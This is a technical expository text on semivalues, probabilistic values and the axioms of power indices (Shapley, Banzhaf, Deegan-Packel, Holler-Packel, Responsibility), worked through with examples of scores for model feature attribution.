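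Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, treats ξ as a player's belief about when he will join. Under the uniform measure, each player thinks of himself as he thinks of everyone else. Under the Banzhaf value, each player expects to be in the middle of the order, which cannot be true of them all. Weber concludes that adding up the scores makes little sense, because the sum would mix different players' probabilities. The Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue and the only one in which the players' expectations are consistent.

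He gives a voting example in which the inconsistency has odd effects. Three major players have 40, 30 and 20 votes, a large number of minor players share another 10, and 55 votes are enough to win. Suppose we divide the Banzhaf scores by their sum, as most applications had done. As the number of minor players grows, the scores of all three major players approach zero. But if the largest player gives a tiny part of his voting weight to the minor players, the major players' scores approach 1/3 each, so he raises his own score by giving votes away.

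The cause is a coincidence in the original numbers. The players with 30 and 20 votes, joined by half of the minor players, have exactly 55 votes. When a minor player joins, about half of the others are likely to be present already, so he has a relatively high chance of tipping the result. Each chance is still small, but their sum grows without limit, and dividing by it drives the major players' scores toward zero. A slight change in the votes removes the coincidence.

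Weber takes such results as an argument against using any semivalue other than the Shapley value to measure voting power. The argument from beliefs is weaker for features, which have none. The formula can also be read in a way that involves no conflict, because the same random set can be used for every feature. Suppose we draw t from ξ once and put each feature into the set with probability t. A feature's semivalue score is then the expected difference between the set's worth with the feature and its worth without it. Under either reading, the voting example is still a warning about normalized Banzhaf scores.

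### Where all semivalues agree

Because of the projection axiom, dropping efficiency has no effect on additive games, where the scores of every semivalue still sum to v(N).

Some models produce such games. Suppose a model outputs 2x1 + 3x2, and each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. If v is the expected output, fixing x1 at 1 raises it by 1 and fixing x2 at 1 raises it by 1.5, whichever is fixed first. Every semivalue therefore gives the scores 1 and 1.5 at the instance (1,1). They sum to 2.5, which is the prediction of 5 minus the average output of 2.5.

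Semivalues can disagree only about interactions, and the moments say by how much. Write the game as a sum of terms m_T u_T, one for each nonempty set T, where the number m_T is the part of the worth that appears only when all of T is present. The score of player i is then

ψᵢ(v) = Σ m_T × α₍|T|−1₎,

where the sum runs over the sets T that contain i. Since α₀ is always 1, each player receives the whole of his own single-player term. For a pair, each member receives the fraction α₁, the mean of ξ. This is 1/2 for both the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, so the two coincide on every game whose terms involve at most two players. They separate when three players interact, where each member receives 1/3 of the term under the Shapley value and 1/4 under the Banzhaf value.

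### Which semivalues are continuous?

Dubey, Neyman and Weber also asked when a small change in a game causes only a small change in the scores. They measured the size of a game by its variation, which is the largest total of rises and falls in worth that can occur as a coalition grows from the empty set to N. If the game is monotonic, the variation is v(N).

Dubey, Neyman and Weber proved that a semivalue is continuous exactly when ξ has a bounded density g. The absolute values of the scores then sum to at most the game's variation multiplied by the maximum of g, and no smaller factor works for all games. The Shapley value has g = 1 everywhere, so its factor is 1. The Banzhaf value and the other binomial semivalues put all the mass of ξ at one point, so ξ has no density and these semivalues are not continuous.

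The proof relies on games in which worth changes only within a narrow window. In one such game, with a large number k of players, each new member adds 1/k to a coalition's worth while the coalition contains between 45 and 55 per cent of the players, and nothing outside that range, so the variation is 0.1. Under the Shapley value, a player arrives within the window about one time in ten, so the scores sum to about 0.1. Under the Banzhaf value, a player almost always joins a coalition of close to half the others, so each score is nearly 1/k and the scores sum to nearly 1, ten times the variation. We can make this factor as large as we like by narrowing the window.

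This matters little for a model with a fixed number of features. Each score is then a finite weighted sum of worths, so every semivalue is continuous for that n. The Banzhaf value lacks a single factor that works for all n. With n players, the smallest possible factor is n times the largest coefficient cₖ. For the Shapley value this is always 1, and for the Banzhaf value it is 1.5 with four players and about 8 with 101. Errors in estimating v can therefore have a larger combined effect on Banzhaf scores than on Shapley scores, and the gap widens slowly as features are added.

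### Games with a continuum of players

The second half of the paper deals with games that have infinitely many players, none of whom matters alone. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, considers cases such as a corporation with a few major stockholders and an "ocean" of minor ones. The games in the 1981 theorem have no major players. The players are the points of an interval, and a coalition is a subset of it.

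The theorem covers a space of games called pNA. A typical game in it has the form v(S) = f(μ(S)), where μ(S) is the coalition's share of the stock, no single player has a positive share, and f is a function with f(0) = 0 that equals the integral of its derivative. The space consists of all combinations of such games and their limits, and μ may differ from game to game.

A single player has no marginal contribution in such a game, so the theory uses a rate of change. Imagine a coalition that is a perfect sample of the population, containing a fraction t of every kind of player. Now let in slightly more of the members of S and measure how fast the worth rises. A semivalue averages this rate over all t, using a bounded density g. When v(S) = f(μ(S)), the rate is f′(t) μ(S), and the score of S is

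μ(S) × ∫ f′(t) g(t) dt.

For example, if f(x) = x², the Shapley value (g = 1) gives S the score μ(S). The density g(t) = 2t puts more weight on large samples, where an extra player adds more, and gives S the score (4/3)μ(S). If f(x) = x, the game is additive and every density gives μ(S).

*Value Theory Without Efficiency* proves that every semivalue on pNA has this form. Players with equal shares are interchangeable in f(μ(S)), so by symmetry the scores must be a multiple of μ. This multiple depends linearly and continuously on f′, so it equals the integral of f′ against some bounded function g. Monotonicity makes g non-negative, and projection makes its integral 1. A limiting argument extends the result from these games to all of pNA.

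There is therefore no Banzhaf value on pNA, because it would have to use the derivative of f at exactly 1/2, and the functions in this space need not have a derivative there. Neyman credits Dubey with showing that on a smaller space, where f must have a continuous derivative, every measure ξ gives a semivalue, including those that put all their mass at one point.

### Weber's probabilistic values

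Symmetry is also open to question when the aim is for each player to assess his own prospects, because one player may know that certain partners are likely to approach him while another has no such knowledge. Weber's 1988 chapter *Probabilistic values for games* contrasts these individual assessments with an equitable division of wealth. Since the assessments may rest on private information, there is no reason to expect them to be jointly efficient.

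A probabilistic value gives player i the score

Σ Pᵢ(S) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the numbers Pᵢ(S) are non-negative and sum to 1 over the sets S without i. They may depend on who is in S as well as on how many members it has, and each player may have different ones. With four players, each has eight weights that sum to 1, which leaves 28 free choices in all. A semivalue on four players leaves three.

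*A Note on Multinomial Probabilistic Values* lists the axioms behind this family: linearity, positivity (the monotonicity axiom above) and the dummy-player property, under which a player who adds the same amount to every coalition must receive that amount. Semivalues are the probabilistic values that also satisfy anonymity, which makes the weights depend only on the size of a coalition.

For voting games, where every worth is 0 or 1, Weber derives the same formula from two conditions on a single player's score. First, the score lies between 0 and 1, and equals the player's own worth if he is a dummy player. Second, the score is a sum over coalitions, in which each coalition contributes one constant if it wins and another if it loses. The proof uses games in which player i is null, starting with the coalition of all the other players and working down to smaller ones. Player i's score must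 be zero in these games, so the constants for S and for S with i cancel unless i changes the outcome. Weber interprets Pᵢ(S) as the probability that the members of S will invite player i to join them. Player i's score is then the probability that his joining turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

For features, this freedom could let the weights reflect knowledge about how the inputs arise. For example, a lender who always learns an applicant's age first could put no weight on sets that omit age when scoring the other features. But two features with identical roles in the model may then receive different scores, and a reader would need to know the weights to see why.

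One can also drop symmetry and keep efficiency. *Value theory without symmetry* studies the resulting values, called quasi-values, and shows that they are the random-order values, the scores that make up the Weber set. If there are infinitely many players of each type and symmetry holds within each type, one can generate the order of arrival by drawing each player's arrival time independently from a distribution shared by all players of that type. Unlike in the arrival story for semivalues, the same arrival times are used for every player's score, which makes the scores efficient.

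## What total does a semivalue distribute, and does the total determine the value?

The Banzhaf scores of the four-feature classifier are 5/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. They sum to 5/4 because of the weights that the Banzhaf value gives to sets of each size. We can also start from a given total and ask which weights produce it.

### Adding up the scores

A semivalue score is a weighted sum of marginal contributions, with weight pₛ on joining a set of size s. To find the total, take a set T with k members and count how often its worth appears when we add all n scores. For each of the k members, v(T) appears with a plus sign and weight pₖ₋₁, because that member can join the rest of T. For each of the n − k other features, v(T) appears with a minus sign and weight pₖ, because that feature can join T. The total is therefore

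Σᵢ ψᵢ(v) = Σ_T [ k pₖ₋₁ − (n − k) pₖ ] × v(T), where k = |T|.

The empty set has only the minus term, and the full set has only the plus term.

For the Banzhaf value with four features, every weight is 1/8, so the coefficient of a set of size k is (2k − 4)/8. Of the five sufficient sets, {1,2} adds 0, the three sets of size 3 add 1/4 each, and the full set adds 1/2, for a total of 5/4.

The coefficient of a set is also the amount by which the total falls if that set stops being sufficient. Suppose {1,3,4} stopped being sufficient and the other four sufficient sets stayed the same. Under the Banzhaf value, features 1, 3 and 4 would each lose 1/8, and feature 2 would gain 1/8 because it would become critical in the full set. The total would fall from 5/4 to 1. Under the Shapley value, features 1, 3 and 4 would each lose 1/12 and feature 2 would gain 1/4, so the total would not change.

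Grouping the sets by size gives a formula that is easier to interpret. Write v̄ₖ for the mean worth of all sets of size k, and cₖ for the total weight that a feature's score puts on sets of size k. Then the total is

n × Σₖ cₖ × ( v̄ₖ₊₁ − v̄ₖ ),

where k runs from 0 to n − 1. In the example, the mean worths for sizes 0 to 4 are 0, 0, 1/6, 3/4 and 1, so the steps between them are 0, 1/6, 7/12 and 1/4. The Shapley value multiplies every step by 1, and the steps add up to the whole rise in worth. The Banzhaf value multiplies them by 1/2, 3/2, 3/2 and 1/2. Its total is larger here because most of the rise happens in the middle.

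The Banzhaf total can be tiny when the rise happens at the end. Take a classifier that outputs 1 if an odd number of its ten features equal 1, and an instance for which the output is 1. With all inputs equally likely, the expected output stays at 1/2 until all ten features are fixed, then jumps to 1. The Shapley scores are 1/20 each and sum to 1/2. The Banzhaf scores are 1/1,024 each and sum to about 0.01. Someone who read the Banzhaf scores as parts of the prediction would conclude that the features hardly matter, although changing any one of them reverses the output.

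### Efficiency allows only one set of weights

Efficiency requires the total to equal v(N) − v(∅) for every v. A game in which a single set T has worth 1 and every other set has worth 0 isolates the coefficient of T. The coefficient must therefore be 1 for the full set and 0 for every other nonempty set:

n pₙ₋₁ = 1, and k pₖ₋₁ = (n − k) pₖ for k from 1 to n − 1.

The first equation gives the weight on the largest sets, and each of the others gives the weight on sets one feature smaller. With four features, p₃ is 1/4, p₂ is a third of that, or 1/12, p₁ is also 1/12, and p₀ is three times p₁, or 1/4. The general solution is pₛ = s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, the Shapley weight. The coefficient of the empty set is then −n p₀ = −1, as efficiency requires. This proves that the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue. *Value Theory Without Efficiency* states this result without a separate proof. The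 argument doesn't use the conditions that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1 over the sets a feature can join, so allowing negative weights would not produce another efficient value.

### The total as a rate of growth

The random sets behind the 1981 theorem give another formula for the total. Let h(t) be the expected worth of a set that each feature joins independently with probability t. In the example, such a set contains features 1 and 2 with probability t², and features 1, 3 and 4 with probability t³. It contains all four with probability t⁴, which we subtract to avoid counting that case twice:

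h(t) = t² + t³ − t⁴.

If we raise only feature i's probability by a small amount ε, feature i joins the set an extra ε of the time and adds its marginal contribution when it does. The expected worth rises by ε times i's score under the binomial semivalue at t. Raising every feature's probability together adds these effects, so the scores at t sum to the derivative h′(t). Any other semivalue covered by the theorem averages the binomial scores over its measure ξ, so its total is

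Σᵢ ψᵢ(v) = ∫ h′(t) dξ(t).

In the example, h′(t) = 2t + 3t² − 4t³.

| Measure ξ | Total in the example |
|---|---|
| All mass at 0 | 0 |
| All mass at 1/4 | 5/8 |
| All mass at 1/2 (Banzhaf) | 5/4 |
| All mass at 3/4 | 3/2 |
| All mass at 1 | 1 |
| Uniform (Shapley) | 1 |

With all mass at 0, the total is 0 because no feature is sufficient alone. With all mass at 1, only feature 1 gets a nonzero score, because it is the only one whose removal from the full set matters. The derivative peaks at about 1.50, near t = 0.73, so none of these semivalues can reach the Deegan-Packel total of 2. Weights chosen for four features alone can exceed 2. For example, putting all the weight on sets of size 2 gives a total of 4 × 7/12 = 7/3. But no semivalue on the infinite universe has those weights, because they cannot be extended in a way that keeps the scores the same when a null feature is added.

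For the Shapley value, the total is the integral of h′, which equals h(1) − h(0) = v(N) − v(∅). The formula also gives another proof that only the uniform measure gives an efficient semivalue. In the game u_T, where T has r members, h(t) = tʳ, so the total is r times the average of tʳ⁻¹ under the measure. Efficiency requires this total to be 1, so the average must be 1/r for every r, and only the uniform measure has these moments.

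The same function h explains the SHAP total of 11/16. An absent feature in SHAP still equals 1 half the time when all inputs are equally likely, so if each feature is fixed at 1 with probability t, it equals 1 with probability (1 + t)/2. The classifier outputs 1 exactly when the features equal to 1 form a sufficient set, so the expected output is h((1 + t)/2). As t goes from 0 to 1, this grows from h(1/2) = 5/16 to h(1) = 1, an increase of 11/16. SHAP therefore distributes only the growth of h above t = 1/2, whereas the Shapley score on the 0/1 function distributes all of it. The same is true of individual scores. Feature 1's binomial score is t + t² − t³. Integrating it from 0 to 1 gives its Shapley score, 7/12, and integrating it from 1/2 to 1 gives its SHAP score, 83/192.

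### From totals back to weights

Different semivalues can have the same total on one game, so the total does little to identify which one produced it. In the example, h′(t) equals 1 at t = 1 and at about t = 0.39, so the binomial semivalues at those two points both have total 1, as does the Shapley value. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the binomial semivalue at 1, about 0.48, 0.33, 0.09 and 0.09 for the one at 0.39, and about 0.58, 0.25, 0.08 and 0.08 for the Shapley value.

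A total prescribed for every game is much more informative. Fix the number of features, and consider values that are linear and symmetric and give null features zero. The dimension count for semivalues shows that each is a weighted sum of marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on set size but may now be negative. Suppose we prescribe a total that is linear in v, with coefficient aₖ on each set of size k. By symmetry, sets of the same size must have the same coefficient. We can then solve for the weights from the largest sets downward:

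pₙ₋₁ = aₙ / n, and pₖ₋₁ = [ aₖ + (n − k) pₖ ] / k.

Each step has exactly one solution, so exactly one such value has the prescribed total. For example, the Banzhaf total for four features has coefficients 1/2, 1/4, 0 and −1/4 on sets of size 4, 3, 2 and 1. The equations give p₃ = 1/8, then p₂ = (1/4 + 1/8)/3 = 1/8, then p₁ = 1/8 and p₀ = 1/8.

The result depends on all three conditions. Equal shares of v(N), scores from one fixed order and rescaled Banzhaf scores can all have the same total as the Shapley value when v(∅) = 0, but each breaks one of the conditions.

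A value determined by its total can still be a poor one. Suppose the scores of four features must sum to the mean worth of the two-feature sets. The equations give p₃ = p₂ = 0, p₁ = 1/12 and p₀ = 1/4. In the example, features 1 and 2 then score 1/12 each, and features 3 and 4 score 0, although both belong to a minimal sufficient set. In an additive game with four players, the scores sum to half of v(N), so the value isn't a semivalue.

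### Totals for one model and its smaller games

These arguments compare many games. Hart describes a result by himself and Andreu Mas-Colell that needs only one game and its subgames. Assign each set S a number P(S), called its potential, with P(∅) = 0, and let feature i's score in S be P(S) minus the potential of S without i. If v(∅) = 0 and the scores in every S must sum to v(S), then

|S| × P(S) = v(S) + Σ P(S without i),

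where the sum runs over the members of S. We can calculate every potential from this equation, starting with the smallest sets, and the resulting scores are the Shapley value.

In the example, {1,2} has potential 1/2, and all other sets of at most two features have potential 0. The sets {1,2,3} and {1,2,4} also have potential 1/2, {1,3,4} has 1/3, and {2,3,4} has 0. The full set has potential (1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3)/4 = 7/12. Feature 2 therefore scores 7/12 − 1/3 = 1/4, as before.

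The recursion also works with other totals in place of v(S), such as the Banzhaf total of the game restricted to S. This total is 1 for {1,2}, {1,2,3} and {1,2,4}, 3/4 for {1,3,4} and 5/4 for the full set. The full set then has potential 5/8 and {1,3,4} has 1/4, so feature 2 scores 3/8, its Banzhaf score. The method recovers every semivalue on the infinite universe. This follows from the moment formula for the scores, because the term m_T u_T adds m_T times the moment α₍|T|−1₎ to the potential of every set that contains T, and removing any member of T subtracts exactly that amount. But the method requires a total for every subset of the features, and it makes the strong assumption that all the scores come from one potential.

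### The argument for 0/1 functions

The equations for the weights do not carry over directly to 0/1 functions. We isolated the coefficient of T with a game in which only T has worth 1. A 0/1 function for sufficient sets can have this form only if T is the full set, because every set larger than T is also sufficient. Additivity cannot be used either, since the sum of two 0/1 functions is not a 0/1 function. Einy and Haimanko point out in *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom* that the 1981 lemma cannot be applied directly to voting games, which have the same structure.

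They replace additivity with the transfer axiom, which Dubey introduced in 1975. Given v and w, let v ∨ w give worth 1 to the sets that are sufficient in at least one of them, and let v ∧ w give worth 1 to the sets that are sufficient in both. The axiom requires each element's scores for v ∨ w and v ∧ w to have the same sum as its scores for v and w. Equivalently, if the same sets become sufficient in two functions, the scores must change by the same amounts in both.

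The transfer axiom lets us break a 0/1 function into the games u_T by inclusion and exclusion over its minimal sufficient sets. In the example, the scores for v must equal the scores for u_{1,2} plus those for u_{1,3,4} minus those for u_{1,2,3,4}, just as under additivity. If we also assume symmetry and the null-player axiom, n numbers again determine the whole value, and Einy and Haimanko recover the formula with weights pₛ.

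They then use the threshold games from the proof of the 1981 lemma, in which a set is sufficient if it has more than s members. Each feature scores cₛ, so the total is n cₛ. The totals on these n games therefore determine all the weights. For four features, the totals are as follows.

| Number of features needed | Shapley | Banzhaf | Binomial, t = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 27/16 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/2 | 27/16 |
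| 3 | 1 | 3/2 | 9/16 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/16 |

So the total still determines the value on 0/1 functions if the value satisfies transfer, symmetry and the null-player axiom. But some totals are incompatible with transfer, such as the number of minimal sufficient sets. This number is 1 for u_{1,2}, 1 for u_{1,3}, 2 for the function that accepts either pair, and 1 for the function that requires both. The two sides of the transfer equation are therefore 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 1 = 2, so no value with this total, including the Deegan-Packel index, can satisfy transfer.

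### Characterizing the Banzhaf value by its total or by merging

Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley derived the Banzhaf index from axioms in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979). In *Alternative Axiomatic Characterizations of the Shapley and Banzhaf Values* (1995), Feltkamp describes their result as similar to Dubey's 1975 characterization of the Shapley value on voting games and extends both results to all games.

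Dubey's 1975 list of axioms included efficiency, which the Banzhaf index does not satisfy, so a parallel list for that index needs a different total. The obvious candidate is the number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. A swing is a pair consisting of a sufficient set and a feature critical to it. The example has ten swings, so its total is 10/8. If we prescribe this total along with transfer, symmetry and the null-player axiom, the threshold games allow only the Banzhaf weights.

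This total is the sum of the Banzhaf scores, so the axiom seems close to assuming its conclusion. But we can compute the total without knowing which features are critical, either from the sizes of the sufficient sets or as h′(1/2). The total measures how quickly a random set becomes more likely to be sufficient as the chance of including each feature passes one half. The theorem does not settle whether an explanation ought to distribute that quantity.

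Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, started from the merging of two players, here features i and j, so that every set contains both or neither. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry and the Banzhaf value*, sets out Lehrer's results and their central property, 2-efficiency, which requires the merged feature's score to equal the sum of the two separate scores.

If we merge features 2 and 3 in the example, feature 1 and the merged feature are together sufficient, and feature 4 becomes null. The merged feature's Banzhaf score is 1/2, which equals the sum of the separate Banzhaf scores of features 2 and 3, 3/8 + 1/8. Its Shapley score is also 1/2, but the separate Shapley scores of features 2 and 3 sum to 1/3. The Shapley value instead preserves the total when all the features merge into one.

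The Banzhaf value is 2-efficient because each feature is present half the time when we score the other. If we average i's contributions with and without j, do the same for j with and without i, and add the two averages, we get the worth that the pair adds together. No other semivalue on the infinite universe is 2-efficient. When u_T has two members and we merge them, 2-efficiency requires 2α₁ = 1, so the mean of ξ is 1/2. When u_T has three members and we merge two of them, it requires 2α₂ = α₁, so the mean of ξ² is 1/4. The variance of ξ is then 1/4 − (1/2)² = 0, so all its mass must be at 1/2. *The axiom of equivalence to individual power and the Banzhaf index* (2018) derives the Banzhaf index on voting games from a different condition on pairs, that their joint power must equal the power of some single player in some game.

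Lehrer's characterization for all games assumes additivity, symmetry and the dummy-player axiom, which Weber's probabilistic values also satisfy. Its only other requirement is that merging two players never lowers their joint score. Casajus shows that symmetry is redundant, and that 2-efficiency and the dummy-player axiom alone are enough.

His proof uses merging to create the missing symmetry. For example, suppose three features, with scores x, y and z, are sufficient only together. Merging feature 3 into feature 1 gives a game in which two features are needed, and feature 1 scores x + z. Merging feature 3 into feature 2 gives the same game, and feature 2 scores y + z. Merging the two remaining features leaves a single feature, which must score 1 by the dummy-player axiom, so x + y + 2z = 1. Merging feature 1 or feature 2 first instead gives 2x + y + z = 1 and x + 2y + z = 1. The only solution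 is 1/4 for each feature, which is the Banzhaf score.

2-efficiency means that encoding one property as two columns instead of one does not change its combined score. This does not extend to three columns. In the example, merging features 2, 3 and 4 gives a feature with Banzhaf score 1/2, but their separate scores sum to 5/8. The difference arises because merging features 2 and 3 reduces feature 4's score from 1/8 to 0. That merge also lowers the total over all features from 5/4 to 1.

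### Recovering the Shapley value without assuming efficiency

Einy and Haimanko object to efficiency because we may need a power index to compare a player's power across games, and normalizing each game separately could make that comparison invalid. The same concern arises when we compare a feature's scores across instances. Einy and Haimanko replace efficiency with the gain-loss axiom, which requires that if a player's score is higher in one voting game than in another, some other player's score is lower. The axiom does not specify which other player's score is lower or by how much.

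Gain-loss, together with transfer, symmetry and the null-player axiom, determines the Shapley value up to a constant factor. By symmetry, all players score the same in a threshold game. If they scored more in one threshold game than in another, everyone would gain and nobody would lose, which would violate gain-loss. The scores must therefore be the same in all n threshold games, which makes all the coefficients cₛ equal. Replacing the null-player axiom with the dummy-player axiom sets the constant to 1. The Banzhaf value violates gain-loss with four players, because every player's score rises from 1/8 to 3/8 when the threshold drops from four to two.

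Laruelle and Valenciano used a condition closer to efficiency in *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited* (2001). As Einy and Haimanko describe it, when a minimal winning coalition stops winning, its members' total loss must equal the other players' total gain. This makes the coefficient of every set except N zero in the formula for the total, so the total is the same in every voting game.

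*Generalized Coleman-Shapley indices and total-power monotonicity* lets the total vary but requires that it never fall when more coalitions become winning. For a semivalue, this means k pₖ₋₁ ≥ (n − k) pₖ for every size k below n, or equivalently that the coefficients cₖ never increase with k. The Banzhaf value fails this test because its total falls from 3/2 to 1/2 when any one feature suffices instead of any two. A measure ξ that is uniform on [0, q] passes because its total is (h(q) − h(0))/q. With q = 1/2, this total is 5/8 in the example, twice the proportion of sufficient sets.

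*The Shapley value without efficiency and additivity* (Casajus, 2012 working paper; final version 2014) removes additivity as well. On general games, gain-loss applies only to pairs of games with the same v(N). Casajus combines it with the dummy-player axiom and differential marginality, which requires the difference between two players' scores to depend only on the differences between their marginal contributions. The Shapley value is the only value that satisfies all three.

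The simplest case, a multiple λu_T, shows where the total comes from. In both λu_T and the additive game that gives each member of T the amount λ/|T|, the full set is worth λ and players outside T score zero. In the additive game, the dummy-player axiom makes each member's score λ/|T|. By differential marginality, moving to λu_T changes all the members' scores by the same amount. Gain-loss rules out a shared rise, because nobody would lose, and a shared fall, because nobody would gain, so each member's score stays at λ/|T|. Casajus extends this to all games by replacing one term of v at a time with an additive game.

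The dummy-player axiom sets the total on additive games, and gain-loss extends it to games with the same v(N). Efficiency is not one of the axioms, but the condition on v(N) already singles out the worth of the full set as what matters for the total. Einy and Haimanko think this condition significantly limits the appeal of gain-loss for general games.

Casajus's theorem fails on 0/1 functions. His counterexample gives a feature a score of 1 if it alone decides the outcome, and otherwise gives every feature half its Shapley score. This rule satisfies all three axioms, but in the four-feature classifier its scores are 7/24, 1/8, 1/24 and 1/24, which sum to 1/2. The transfer axiom excludes the rule because it requires a feature's scores for two functions to have the same sum as its scores for their ∨ and ∧. With two features, feature 1's scores for u_{1} and u_{2} sum to 1, but its scores for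 u_{1} ∨ u_{2} and u_{1} ∧ u_{2} are 1/4 each, which sum to 1/2.

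## What totals do scores built from sufficient sets have?

The Deegan-Packel index fails the transfer axiom, so its total does not follow from the results on semivalues. The index uses only the list of minimal sufficient sets for a prediction. Biradar and colleagues call any rule of this kind an aggregator and study three.

### Three scores from one list

The Holler-Packel index counts the minimal sufficient sets that contain a feature, the Deegan-Packel index adds up 1/|S| over those sets S, and the Responsibility index is 1/|S| for the smallest of them. A feature in no such set scores 0 under all three.

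The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel scores come from the study of voting. Biradar and colleagues note that Jinqiang Yu, Alexey Ignatiev and Peter Stuckey independently proposed them for explaining models, under the names formal feature attribution and weighted formal feature attribution. Responsibility adapts a measure of causal strength by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern.

In the example of the lender, the applicant has three minimal sufficient sets: age with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone.

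| Feature | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Purpose | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Credit score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bank balance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Holler-Packel gives every feature the same score, even though the credit score alone is enough to secure the loan, while age is enough only together with purpose. Deegan-Packel and Responsibility agree here because no feature belongs to more than one set.

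In a second example from the same paper, the three scores don't all rank the features the same way. Another lender turns down a 22-year-old who wants to buy real estate and has a credit score of 0 and 50,000 in the bank. The minimal sufficient sets for the rejection are {age, credit}, {age, bank} and {purpose, credit, bank}. Age, credit and bank each belong to two sets, so they tie under Holler-Packel with 2 each. They also tie under Responsibility, with 1/2 each. Deegan-Packel puts age first, with 1 against 5/6 for credit and bank, because both sets containing age are small. Purpose comes last under all three. The totals are 7 for Holler-Packel, 3 for Deegan-Packel and 11/6 for Responsibility.

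### The total selects the index

Biradar and colleagues hold three axioms fixed: symmetry, null feature and minimal monotonicity. Null feature requires that a feature in no minimal sufficient set score zero. Minimal monotonicity requires that a feature score at least as high in a second explanation problem as in a first if every minimal sufficient set containing it in the first is also a minimal sufficient set in the second. If the minimal sufficient sets containing the feature are the same in both problems, its scores must be equal.

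A feature's score can therefore depend only on the sets that contain it. Adding or removing other sets has no effect.

Biradar and colleagues prove that, under these axioms, Deegan-Packel is the only score whose total is the number of minimal sufficient sets, and Holler-Packel is the only one whose total is the sum of the features' counts.

The proofs use induction on the number of sets, which the four-feature classifier illustrates. Its minimal sufficient sets at (1,1,1,1) are {1,2} and {1,3,4}. The argument starts with the simpler classifier x1 AND x2, whose only minimal sufficient set is {1,2}. Features 3 and 4 score zero, and features 1 and 2 have equal scores by symmetry. The Deegan-Packel total is 1, so features 1 and 2 score 1/2 each. The Holler-Packel total is 2, so they score 1 each.

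In the original classifier, feature 2 still belongs only to {1,2}, so by minimal monotonicity its score is unchanged. Similarly, features 3 and 4 keep the scores they would have if {1,3,4} were the only set, which are 1/3 each for Deegan-Packel and 1 each for Holler-Packel. Feature 1's score is the rest of the total, which is 2 − 1/2 − 2/3 = 5/6 for Deegan-Packel and 5 − 3 = 2 for Holler-Packel.

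This argument needs the total only because feature 1 belongs to every set. When no feature belongs to every set, as in both loan examples, all the scores follow from problems with fewer sets. For the accepted applicant, the scores of all four features follow from the three sets taken one at a time, and so do the totals of 4 and 3. Prescribing a total of 5 for her while keeping the single-set totals would contradict the other axioms.

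### How much does the Holler-Packel axiom assume?

The Holler-Packel total equals the sum of the sizes of the minimal sufficient sets. Each feature's score is the number of these sets that contain it, so adding the scores and adding the set sizes both count every membership once. The axiom looks circular because it gives the total as the sum of the index itself, but the total can be calculated from the set sizes without knowing any feature's score.

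The new description helps only a little, because the axiom is very close to stating the index outright. For a single set of k features, it makes k equal scores sum to k, so each score is 1. The Deegan-Packel axiom has a clearer rationale, which is that every reason for the prediction deserves the same amount of credit, however many features it involves.

The proof works for many totals. Suppose a minimal sufficient set of size k adds some non-negative amount w(k) to the total. Then exactly one aggregator satisfies the other axioms, and it gives each member of the set w(k)/k. With w(k) = k this is Holler-Packel, and with w(k) = 1 it is Deegan-Packel. With w(k) = 1/k each member receives 1/k², which favours small sets even more strongly. The other axioms do not favour any of these choices, so choosing a score amounts to deciding how much a set of each size should add to the total.

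### Responsibility, unit efficiency and contraction

Responsibility also satisfies null feature, symmetry and minimal monotonicity. If we prescribed its own sum as the total, the same proof would therefore show that it is the only score with these properties and that total. But that sum has no obvious meaning. The rejected applicant's 11/6, for example, comes from looking up the smallest set for each of the four features and adding the resulting scores.

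Biradar and colleagues take another route. They replace minimal monotonicity with minimum size monotonicity, under which a feature's score depends only on the size of the smallest set containing it, and a smaller set never gives a lower score. They then need to fix the score for each size, and they use two properties to do it:

- Unit efficiency: a feature that is sufficient alone scores 1.
- Contraction: if we merge several features into one, the merged feature scores no more than the separate scores added together. The two are equal if the merged features form a minimal sufficient set that is the smallest one for each of its members.

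Contraction applies only when none of the merged features is null. Suppose {1,2} is the only minimal sufficient set. Merging features 1 and 2 produces a feature that is sufficient on its own, so its score is 1 by unit efficiency. By contraction, the two separate scores sum to 1, and by symmetry each is 1/2. The same argument gives each feature a score of 1/k when the only minimal sufficient set has k features, and minimum size monotonicity extends these values to every other problem.

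The proof that Responsibility satisfies contraction reduces to one inequality. If t of the merged features lie in a minimal sufficient set of size k, merging them can leave a set of size k − t + 1. The merged feature then scores 1/(k − t + 1), while the t separate scores sum to at least t/k. The merged score never exceeds t/k, because (t − 1)(t − k) is never positive when t lies between 1 and k. In the four-feature classifier, features 3 and 4 score 1/3 each, and merging them gives a feature that scores 1/2. Lehrer's condition for the Banzhaf value was the reverse of contraction, requiring that merging two players never lower their joint score.

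The axioms still prescribe a total, but only in the simplest problems. We could replace unit efficiency and contraction with the requirement that the scores sum to 1 whenever there is only one minimal sufficient set. Together with symmetry, this requirement gives the score 1/k directly.

### Why a total of 1 conflicts with minimal monotonicity

Biradar and colleagues prove that no aggregator can satisfy null feature, symmetry and minimal monotonicity if its scores must always sum to 1, as the Shapley value's do on the 0/1 function. If {1,2} is the only minimal sufficient set, features 1 and 2 score 1/2 each. If {3,4} is the only one, features 3 and 4 score 1/2 each. In a problem with both sets, all four features must keep these scores, which sum to 2 rather than 1.

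Létoffé and colleagues nevertheless list a Deegan-Packel score with total 1. They divide both the Deegan-Packel and the Holler-Packel scores by the number of minimal sufficient sets. They say their formulas exactly match those of Biradar and colleagues, but Biradar and colleagues do not divide by this number.

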